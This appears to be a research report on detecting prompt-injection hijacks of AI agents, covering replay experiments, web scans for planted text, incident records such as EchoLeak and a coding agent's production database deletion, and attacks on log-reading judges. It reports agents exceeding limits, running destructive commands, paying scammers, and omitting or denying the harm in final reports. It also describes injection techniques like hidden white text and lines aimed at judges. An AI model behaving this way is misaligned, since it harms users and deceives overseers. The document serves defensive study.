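No result from nine such replays could be more lopsided, so there is no probability of a more extreme result to add to this figure. Even if the analyst had tested 20 passages and picked the most striking result, the chance of getting one this lopsided by luck would be at most 20 × 0.00035, or 0.7%.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. The estimate is 60 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for how often the agent sends the quotes when the line is present runs from about 32% to 84%. The rate without the line is also uncertain. If the agent sent the quotes in 18% of replays without the line, a set of 15 would still show none about one time in twenty.

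A passage may have caused the action even if replays fail to reproduce it. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol followed 3.1% of injections on the first attempt. If a passage had a 3.1% chance of working in each replay, the analyst would have only a 38% chance of seeing the action at least once in 15 replays, and would need about 100 replays for a 96% chance. Passages that did cause a hijack probably work more often than the average injection, but the analyst cannot know by how much.

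Deleting the line removes the instruction, but it also shortens the e-mail and removes the supplier's address from that place. A third group of replays could contain a harmless line of the same length, and a fourth could contain the original line with a different address. If the agent then sent the quotes to the new address, the analyst could be much surer that it was following the instruction. The white line also has to stay in the tool result, because pasting it into the user's message would test a different situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct an identical false claim when it appeared as a message from a user, a tool or a memory instead of as their own thought.

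### When the original conditions are gone

If the provider has replaced the model since the run, a replay measures how the new model reacts, and the new model may ignore an injected instruction that the old one followed. Even an unchanged model on a provider's servers may answer the same request differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests with the same random seed to one such model, and none of the four pairs of answers they compared matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. Repeating the replay can account for random variation, but not for a change of model.

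Tools are harder to restore than text. *ReplayRCA* (2026) works in a simulated environment where the same actions always produce the same results. It repeats every recorded action and checks that each result matches the record byte for byte before it changes anything. Outside a simulation, a mailbox has received new mail since the run, and the attacker may have removed the injected line from the web page. If the log kept the tool results in full, the analyst can reuse them up to the suspicious call, but any later step needs a simulated tool.

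Replays from a restored state can also match each other but differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, and restored five copies of each. The copies behaved identically in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original continuation in nine cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 cases when 20% failed. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it too removed the differences. An analyst who lets replays run on should therefore compare an unaltered replay with the original run, not just with other replays. The test used a fixed program in place of a language model, so it does not show whether such errors would change an agent's decisions.

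Even a perfect replay shows only that the passage caused the action, not that the passage was an injection. For example, a supplier's note asking for replies to go to a new address can change where an agent sends mail, and the user may want that change. The analyst still has to establish that a third party wrote the text and that the user's request did not cover the action.

### From one run to the rest of the cluster

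Confirming that an injection hijacked one run does not show what caused the other 29 failures in the e-mail assistant's cluster. The analyst can search their traces for the same line or address and replay a few of those that contain it. If the attacker varied the wording between messages, the analyst would have to trace each run separately.

The search should also cover the runs outside the cluster. Some will contain the line but no forwarded message, because the assistant ignored the line. Others may be hijacks that were never labeled as failures. With these runs included, the analyst could count how many agents read the line and how many followed it.

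## Injections on the open web and in incident records

An operator with complete traces can count how many agents read a planted line and how many followed it. Outsiders don't have those traces, so they have to rely on web scans and incident records. The scans find planted text but don't show whether any agent obeyed it. Incident records describe what agents did, but only in cases that somebody noticed and made public.

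### Scans for planted text

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that stores a snapshot of two to three billion web pages every month. A search for phrases such as "if you are an AI" mostly turned up research papers and articles about prompt injection, so Google had its model Gemini judge whether each passage fitted the text around it, and people checked the results. Most of the remaining injections were pranks, advertising for a business, advice on how to summarise the page, or attempts to keep AI programs away. One of these attempts directed them to a second page that never finishes loading. An agent that followed this instruction would probably time out, and a clustering program could easily group its run with runs that timed out because of a slow server.

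A few injections tried to steal data or delete the user's files. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to succeed and found little sign of the advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025. But the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google reported only the percentage, so the increase could be a few dozen injections or several thousand.

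Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give absolute numbers for an earlier month. They searched about half of the October 2025 crawl, 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were injections. These appeared on 9,676 pages at 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000. An agent's chance of encountering one may be higher or lower, because agents don't choose pages at random and the search missed injections with unfamiliar wording.

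Site operators wrote 80.6% of these injections. More than half of the operators' injections were in HTTP headers, which are fields that servers send with a page but browsers don't display. Injections in headers wouldn't reach an agent that receives only the page's text.

With additional finds from two other search services, Khodayari and colleagues collected 15,387 injections and sorted them by apparent purpose. Some have more than one:

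| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt the model's output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

The injections repeat a small number of templates. The most common one, which tells the model to return random numbers, appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts, and 54 templates account for 95% of all cases. Part of this uniformity comes from the search that found the injections, which could find only text containing a known phrase. An operator who stores tool results could search them for these templates, which would be much easier than recognising hijacks by what the agents did. But such a search would probably miss the white line in supplier C's e-mail, which asks purchasing assistants to forward quotes.

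One operator can also add the same text to every page of a site. For example, one template, a request for a story, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Google's 32% rise may therefore reflect a few operators adding text to many pages rather than a similar rise in the number of attackers.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models follow such text in 5,200 trials, in which 13 models summarised web pages containing injections. Smaller models that received plain text followed the injections in up to 8% of trials. When the input kept the structure of the page, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Many agents convert pages and e-mails to plain text before the model reads them, which removes clues such as white type on a white background. But the trials tested only summarising, so they do not measure how often an agent with a payment tool would pay in response to an injection.

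### Attacks, protests and jokes

It is often unclear whether an injection was meant to do harm. In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint published ten examples from live websites in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. One instructs the agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, another to delete what looks like a backup directory, and a third to provide an API key. Others instruct it to write a poem about corn or keep repeating the word "cows", and one is labelled "AI funnies". The injection that requests the API key also tells the model not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in hacking contests, so it may belong to a puzzle.

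Sewani considers the injections weaponised and writes that each case ends in a real-world action, but documents no agent taking such an action. Google saw similar text and attributed most of it to people experimenting or playing pranks. Google's interpretation fits the published examples better, although the $5,000 instruction would be costly for anyone whose agent followed it, whatever its author intended.

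*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a clearer case of fraud. A page that sold "military glasses" at a fake discount contained hidden text for AI systems that review advertisements. The text repeated the word "APPROVED" and claimed that a compliance team had already checked the advertisement. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a deployed ad checker. If one succeeded, the checker's log would contain an approved advertisement and no error.

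The article starts with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes. A scan for text addressed to AI agents would have to distinguish this harmless instruction from the attacks quoted below it.

### A fake licence for three dollars

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that used planted text to try to collect money. The site posed as the documentation of a Python library called requests-secure-v2 and used keywords to rise in search results. An agent looking for help with the library would find hidden text blaming the error on a missing licence key, which cost $3. The site offered payment by card or in cryptocurrency and produced a fake key after a cryptocurrency payment. Ten GitHub repositories by the same author linked to similar sites.

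Zscaler, a security company, gave a test agent a browser and a payment tool with no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. No real money moved. The test shows that the injection can work on an agent with unusually broad permissions, but Zscaler reports only one result per model, so we don't know how often it works on each.

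The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the fee, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams. Even a payment of the right amount would not prove that an agent made it, because the website showed the same payment options to human visitors.

Zscaler also found a copy of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text in the copy told models to rank it first. None of the 26 models trusted the copy when they also saw the official site. GPT-5.4 trusted it when the official site was missing from the pages it compared, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 trusted it when it saw no other page.

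A summary of such findings can easily report harm that they don't show. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, states that the two campaigns caused "financial losses", but Zscaler documents no losses. Anyone using such entries to count incidents would count planted text as successful theft.

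Operators can still use Zscaler's report, which lists the websites' addresses. Searching stored tool calls and results for those addresses would find every recorded run that visited one of the sites, whether or not the run failed, and the steps after the visit would show whether the agent paid.

### How the route of disclosure shapes the record

The Agent Incident Registry avoids the monitor's mistake by recording harm separately from demonstrations. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. Each record needs a source they could open and a supporting quotation. Harm is recorded as realised only if a real party suffered it, so a successful attack on a live product counts as a demonstration if the researchers affected nobody else.

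The registry also records how each event became public:

| Route of disclosure | Records | Realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt observed in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

In a responsible disclosure, a researcher reports a weakness so that the vendor can fix it, ideally before anyone exploits it. Few of these records involve harm, so the overall harm rate of 38% depends mainly on how many of them the registry contains. If it had another 199 disclosures with the same outcomes, the rate would fall to 186 of 686, or 27%, even though the agents would be no safer.

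In 336 of the records, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 24% of these involved realised harm. The largest source, a research website, supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Without them, the share would be 31%.

Kumar and colleagues claim no failure rates because they do not know how many agents were in use, how many faced the same situation or how many handled it correctly. Blocked attacks seldom become public, so the 84% for events in the wild is not the share of attacks that succeed. The 92 harmful events include other attacks besides hijacks, such as malicious components. Each campaign gets one record, however many customers it harmed.

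The labels also depend on the judgement of a few people. One curator chose them, and a second person reviewed them but could see the curator's choices. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could influence what they collect.

### EchoLeak: a demonstration on a real product

In June 2025, researchers showed that a single e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data in an attack known as EchoLeak. The user did not have to click anything in the e-mail. Copilot retrieved it automatically while answering the user's request, then followed the instructions planted in it.

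A paper about EchoLeak calls it a "real-world" exploit, which is accurate in that the attack worked on a product people were using. But Kumar and colleagues classify it as demonstrated because nobody has documented harm to a customer. An attacker could still have used the weakness before the researchers found it.

Attacks of this kind can leave very little in a trace. In four other injection exploits on shipped products, the agent included an image in its reply, and the product sent data to the attacker when it loaded the image. The agent never called a tool to send the data, so an analyst who searched for unusual tool calls would find none and would have to inspect the network log or the links in the final answer.

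### What caused the reported incidents

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, also tested whether the causes named in incident reports could produce the harm. Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses language-model agents to collect reports and compare them with the most detailed source available. Of 253 records, 76 needed a correction and two contradicted their sources. One headline, for example, blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

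The researchers kept 199 incidents in which an action the agent chose caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Two language models labelled the root cause of each incident, and a third settled disagreements. One researcher checked 30 incidents and agreed with every label. The most common root cause, with 82 incidents, was "untrusted instruction", the root cause behind prompt injection.

Prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on shipped products, but for only two of the 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild. Sixty-two of those 72 incidents involved no attacker. The most common causes were actions on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy, and actions that should have had a limit or required someone's approval.

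The symptoms can still look like those of a hijack. In one incident, a user had told an assistant only to suggest which e-mails to delete. When the assistant shortened its context to save space, it lost this instruction and deleted more than 200 e-mails. An injected instruction could have caused the same deletions. If the public record is representative, an analyst who finds a cluster of unexplained deletions should first check for missing instructions and wrong file paths, although an injection remains possible.

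### Rebuilding an incident with and without its cause

To test a reported cause, Wang and colleagues rebuild the situation offline in two versions. One contains the hazard that the report blames, and the other, the matched control, lacks only that hazard. They run the same model several times in each version and compare how often harm occurs:

τ = Pr[harm | do(hazard present)] − Pr[harm | do(hazard absent)]

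The term "do" means that the experimenters set the condition themselves instead of looking for runs in which it occurred. In July 2025, for instance, the software company Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database. The experimenters rebuild that task in two versions, one in which the software tests use the production database and one in which they use a temporary database. When they rebuild an injection, the first version contains the planted instruction, and in the second version neutral text of the same length replaces it.

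The comparison is the same as in the replay of the chair run, but the researchers don't have the company's trace, so they reconstruct the task from public reports and fill gaps with neutral assumptions. A program, not a language model, then checks the files, payments or sent mail to decide whether harm occurred. A positive result shows that the hazard can cause the harm with current models, but doesn't prove that it did so in the original incident.

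ROGUE-AI produced 108 replications of 96 incidents. Five models each ran every condition three times. They caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control runs. After correction for the number of tests, the difference between hazard and control runs was statistically significant in 32 replications. Another 23 showed some harm but not enough for significance, 51 showed none, and two had no control.

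The researchers then retried the remaining 51 cases with older or weaker models, more turns for the agents, or missing details about the product filled in. This reproduced 39 more, for a total of 96 of 108, or 89%. Because some of these attempts used older or weaker models, the 89% includes mistakes that current models may no longer make. It is also weak evidence of how often the harm would happen, since one success was enough to count as a reproduction.

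The five models did worse in replications without an attacker than in those with untrusted instructions:

| Model | No attacker (48 replications) | Untrusted instructions (43) | All with an attacker (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 7% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 9% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% | 37% |

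For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the difference is one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. The last column shows that attacks in general were not less harmful, since three of the models caused more harm in replications with an attacker than without one. This was largely because of malicious tools and plug-ins that the user had asked the agent to install. The percentages also do not show which danger is more common in use, because the researchers chose incidents to cover many types of cause and setting.

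Current models rarely fell for the best-known injections. In twelve replications of public exploits on shipped products, including EchoLeak, harm occurred in two of 180 runs. But the planted text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 runs for which Wang and colleagues had logs, so many of the harmless runs do not show that the model resisted the injection. The older GPT-4.1-mini, tested later on eight of these exploits, reproduced five, while the five main models each reproduced between zero and four of the eight.

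The replication of EchoLeak was one of 12 that never produced the harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the planted requests as attacks and refused them. This result isn't evidence against the original demonstration, because the replication used different models and Wang and colleagues had only published details to work from.

In another experiment, the researchers took 208 harmful runs, stopped each just before the first harmful step and let the same model choose again, five times with the original text and five times with one change. Removing an attacker's text at least halved the harm in 13 runs, and removing text by a third party who was not an attacker did so in 21. Such third-party text could be an ordinary note or instruction that the agent applied too literally.

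### Rare or unnoticed?

Researchers demonstrated 76 injections on shipped products, but only two of the reported incidents with harm in the wild were injections. This may be because successful injections are rare. Researchers look for weaknesses to publish, and vendors can fix many of them before criminals use them. Most planted text on the web is crude, only 13 of the 15,387 injections were attempts to steal data, and newer models resist most of the attacks in benchmarks.

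The evidence that injections are rare is strongest for public websites. Web scans do not cover private e-mail, shared documents or company chats, where an attacker can target a particular agent and its data. For example, a search of Common Crawl would not have found EchoLeak, because it arrived by e-mail.

Successful injections may also go unnoticed. The attack disclosed data in 44 of the 76 demonstrations, and copying a file leaves the original in place. By contrast, the most common harm in the wild was data loss, in 32 of 72 incidents, and people tend to notice when a database or their photos disappear. Incidents without an attacker may dominate the public record partly because they are easier to notice.

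Agents often fail to report the harm they cause. In ROGUE-AI's tests, the final message omitted or denied it in 77 of 136 harmful runs by Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 by GPT-5.6-luna. A user who relied on these messages could mistake a harmful run for a successful one. Even if the user noticed the damage, a public report might blame the model for an action caused by a planted line, especially if nobody had kept the tool results. A company that found the line might prefer not to publish it.

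The public record contains 62 harmful incidents without an attacker and two harmful injections, a ratio of 31 to one. If both were equally common, incidents without an attacker would have to be about 31 times as likely to become public. That difference is large but possible, since a deleted database is easier to notice than a few copied e-mails. The ratio is also very uncertain because it is based on only two injections. The evidence suggests that crude injections on public web pages are rare, but it doesn't settle whether targeted attacks through private channels are rare too.

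### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

The most direct test would be to audit complete traces, including those of runs that appeared to succeed. Analysts would search the tool results for planted instructions, count the runs that read them and check what each agent did next. If few runs had read planted instructions, hijacks would be rare because agents seldom encounter them. If many had read them but almost none had followed them, the explanation would be that the models resist them. Any hijacks among the apparent successes would show that operators had overlooked them. Analysts should also read a random sample of runs in full, since a phrase search would miss new wording.

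Some website operators may already have data on how often agents obey injections. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 injections that work as traps, such as instructions for agents to contact a particular address. An agent that obeys leaves an entry in the server log at that address. The operators could compare the number of these entries with the number of visits by known AI agents. This estimate would probably overstate how often harmful instructions work, because an agent may be more likely to contact a harmless address than to make a payment.

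Records from the attackers' side would reveal hijacks that the victims had never noticed, though only for attackers who had been identified. A payment company could check whether anyone had bought the fake $3 licence and, if so, ask the buyers whether an agent had made the purchase. Investigators who seized a server that collects stolen data could trace the files back to the agents that sent them.

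Finally, operators could measure how many hijacks their staff and users fail to report. They could send their own agents harmless planted instructions, such as a request to copy a message to an internal test address, without telling the users in advance. If agents followed 60 of these instructions and people reported only two, a low count of publicly known injections would be weak evidence that injections are rare. If people reported 50, it would be much harder to argue that the count is low because operators overlook injections.

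## When a language model reads the logs

Operators who audit their agents' traces for planted instructions rarely read every trace. In most clustering pipelines, a language model labels the runs, summarises them or names the groups. An instruction that an outsider planted for the agent therefore also reaches this second model, which might follow it.

### Where planted text meets a second model

*TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds tests from agents' logs, follows Clio's design. It sorted 20,000 agent sessions by using DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write one short phrase for each session's domain and another for its task. K-means grouped the phrases, and GPT-5.6-Sol named the clusters and checked whether they were coherent. In Dar's Taxi, an agent also investigates new runs on a schedule and posts a digest to the team's Slack channel.

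A model that only writes summaries has no mail tool, so the white line in supplier C's e-mail could do little through it. But supplier C could add a second line for any model that reviews the run. If the model that labels failures followed this line, it would label the run a pass, and the run would never enter a cluster of failures. A distorted summary would put the run in the wrong cluster, and the analyst might not open a cluster with a distorted name. If a program repaired problems automatically, the line could also influence the repair.

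### LogJack: debugging agents that read cloud logs

A second model can do the most damage if it is an agent with tools. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested agents that read cloud logs to diagnose faults and could run commands to fix them. Attackers can easily get text into such logs, because error messages often quote the user input that caused the error. Shah planted commands in 32 realistic log entries and reports and gave each one to eight models five times, for 160 trials per model. The test program intercepted every command, so none was executed.

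A trial counted as a hijack if the first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. Ten further logs contained realistic errors but no attack. Some were reports of resolved incidents that listed the repairs already made, to test whether a model would repeat them. These controls gave 50 trials per model:

| Model | Planted command run | Any dangerous command, planted text | Any dangerous command, no attack | Attack flagged, of 160 trials |
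|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 15 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 14 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 16 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% | 115 |

Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of the trials without an attacker, so finding one in its trace did not show that someone had planted it. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often without an attack as with one. But the planted text did change which commands Claude chose, since Claude copied the planted command exactly in 14 trials.

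The last column shows that a model can recognise an attack and still do harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command and flagged most attacks, but it ran dangerous commands of its own in 31 trials with planted text and in none of the controls. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed the suspicious-looking part of a planted command and ran the rest, which changed a production setting.

When Shah told the agents to report their findings without fixing anything, the hijack rate fell to 30.0% for Llama and to at most 1.9% for the others. With this instruction, no model ran a dangerous command in the controls.

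Shah ran the tests in April 2026, when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were more than a year old. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released models that resist far more injections in the companies' own tests, but a search found no repeat of LogJack on those models. The agents could run any command, so Shah says the results are an upper bound for agents with narrower tools. Shah used text patterns to identify the dangerous commands but had not validated those patterns.

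### Labels, summaries, names and repairs

A model that only writes text about a log can still mislead the people who read it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini in the role of a security analyst. They generated log entries of attacks such as password guessing, and added text meant to make the model play the attack down. The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. For each combination of task, defence and type of planted text, they tested 120 malicious entries. The table gives the success rate of the most effective type:

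| What the model wrote | No defence | Log fields marked as untrusted | Marked, and suspicious phrases removed | Marked, and answer restricted to set wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summary | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommended response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a label. False claims of authority and text that imitated the log's own structure worked much better. The attack distorted 96% of summaries. In those, the model left the attack out, softened it or concluded that nobody needed to act. It did not call the entry harmless outright, so a check for the word "benign" would have missed these summaries.

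GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and the logs were artificial. Newer models may do much better, but operators often choose small ones for this work because the model has to process every run.

If all 24 hijacked runs in the invented log contained text aimed at a weak judge and 68% of it worked, about 16 would pass as successes and only eight would remain among the failures. At 17%, 20 would remain. A distorted summary could also make hijacks easier to find. If the same planted text made the model write the same sentence about many runs, their embeddings would be nearly identical, and the runs could form a cluster that stands out.

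*CLIOPATRA* shows that planted text can pass through a summary and reach the model that names the clusters. The researchers built a local copy of Clio and tried to learn which disease a particular user had mentioned in a chat. They added chats similar to the user's, so that k-means would group them together, and included text meant to survive the summary and make the naming model mention the disease. With Claude models and 1,000 other chats, the planted chats ended up in the user's cluster in 43% of cases. In a stealthier variant, the researchers dictated a harmless-looking description of the cluster that still mentioned the disease.

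Anthropic acknowledged the risk and is exploring stronger filters and access limits. The attack became much harder in a large collection, and with 100,000 other chats it revealed the disease of only 2% of the targeted users in the Claude version. The planted chats made up nearly the whole cluster in these tests, so the tests do not show whether a few planted lines could rename a cluster of 250 agent runs. The tests also used chats rather than agent traces, which are longer and more complex.

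When repair is automatic, a system may act on a wrong description of a failure. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which crafted requests left misleading records in a system's monitoring data. Agents managing the system read these records and compromised it. A filter designed around the structure of the data blocked the attacks without affecting normal work. *Pioneer Agent* poses a different risk because it can retrain a model on corrected answers from a judge. Before retraining, it tests the deployed model to confirm that the weakness is real. This test could show that a reported weakness doesn't exist, but it could not recover a failure that the judge had passed.

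### Obeying the text and misreading the run

A judge can get a run wrong because it followed planted text or because it misunderstood an ordinary record, and these errors need different remedies even though their results look the same.

The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) summarises tests similar to Pandey and Bhujang's measurements of obedience, covering five models and four tasks. On every model, a simple injection in the material under review worked better than a more elaborate one. Attacks on the judge's system prompt succeeded even more often, by an average of 15 percentage points, but someone who plants a line in a web page cannot normally reach that prompt.

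The clearest measurements of misreading come from *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026). Im ran 2,160 customer-service episodes for a simulated airline and shop, and recorded every change to the database. The language-model judge gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of the episodes, but agreed with a comparison of the final database against the correct one in only 56.2%. In one episode, an agent cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy, but the conversation ended politely and the judge passed it.

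Human annotators confirmed 11 such forbidden changes in a sample of 120 episodes. The judge passed 10 or all 11 of them, depending on the version, and giving it the policy or the full transcript did not help. A stronger model passed six. When given the policy, it caught all 11 but also marked most of the correct episodes as failures. No attacker was involved, so a filter for planted text would not have prevented these changes.

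Judges also disagree about where a run went wrong. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), the three main judges agreed exactly on only three of the 57 runs they assessed. More complete evidence would solve only part of the problem. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested three monitoring models on long runs in which an agent had substituted one thing for another. The models failed to locate 22% to 44% of 500 substitutions. The researchers attributed 69% to 77% of these misses to the model's judgement rather than to a file or passage it had not seen.

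Judges can do much better when they are given detailed criteria. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 assessed runs against such criteria and agreed with humans on 96% of 941 decisions, about as often as it agreed with itself when it judged them twice. An operator can write criteria for known requirements, but clustering is meant to find failures that nobody has written criteria for.

Some errors fall between obeying text in a log and misreading it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the recorded reasoning in 800 runs of web agents and left the actions and results unchanged. This raised the judges' rate of false passes by up to 90%. Invented signs of progress misled the judges more than changes of style did. A hijacked agent could have the same effect without addressing the judge, for example by writing that the office manager had approved the message to supplier C.

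An analyst can separate the two kinds of error with the same method as for a hijack, by having the judge read the trace several times with the suspect passage and several times with neutral text in its place. If the verdict consistently differs between the two versions, the passage influenced the judge. If the judge is wrong on both, it probably misread the run. The comparison is easier with a judge as consistent as Im's, whose verdict would rarely change by chance.

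### What the safeguards leave open

Embedding models and text patterns don't carry out instructions, so an operator can use them to group runs without the risk of a language model obeying planted text. But planted text still affects the embedding. In *CLIOPATRA*, the planted chats reached the intended cluster because their wording resembled the target's. Embeddings also lose exact details, such as port numbers and transaction identifiers (*Agent-Native Telemetry*, 2026), which an investigator may need. Text patterns keep these details but find only what somebody thought to look for. Someone also has to interpret the groups, and if a language model does it, it could obey the planted text.

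Taking away a judge's tools limits the damage that text planted in the logs can do. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, a report on the monitoring company Datadog's own agents, note that planted text could sway such a judge's score but could not make it act on a user's behalf. A wrong score can still cause a hijacked run to be left out of the failures. Other programs may also act on the score, so the operator has to check how the judge's output is used.

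An operator can also show the judge less. ScopeJudge (2026) examines how much of a run a judge should see before a security-testing agent makes its next call. A judge that receives only its policy, the user's request and the proposed call sees almost no planted text. In the chair run, those inputs would be enough to show that the office manager had asked for a comparison but the agent was about to send quotes to a supplier. The judge could not tell from them where the idea of sending quotes came from, and it might also flag a legitimate payment whose details came from a bill the user had told the agent to pay. Showing the judge tool results would resolve such cases, but it would also expose the judge to the attacker's text again.

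The recorded effects of an agent's actions are harder to explain away than the agent's own account of its work. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026), agents claimed to have made ten code fixes, but four failed verification, though ten claims are too few for a reliable rate. Im used a simple rule that checked whether a task called for a database change and whether one took place, which caught all 11 forbidden changes without a language model. Saban's records of network commands similarly exposed a judge's errors.

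Applying Im's rule requires knowing in advance whether a task calls for a change. The benchmark supplied that information, but an operator would have to work it out for each request. The rule also checks only whether a change happened. If the office manager had asked the agent to e-mail a summary to a colleague and the agent had sent the quotes to supplier C instead, a rule that checked only for a sent e-mail would have passed the run. The records themselves can also be false. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends comparing metrics, traces and logs, but warns that sources that depend on one another can agree and all be wrong.

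People can check a sample of the original traces, including runs that the judge passed. Zhong and colleagues designed Hodoscope for this kind of review and left the reader to decide what was misbehaviour. The sample has to be large if hijacks are rare. With 24 hijacks in 10,000 runs, an analyst would need to read about 1,250 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and might still fail to recognise it. In the study of failing steps, one human annotator found no mistake in 11 of 30 failed runs and the other found none in 7. They chose the same step in only half of the runs.
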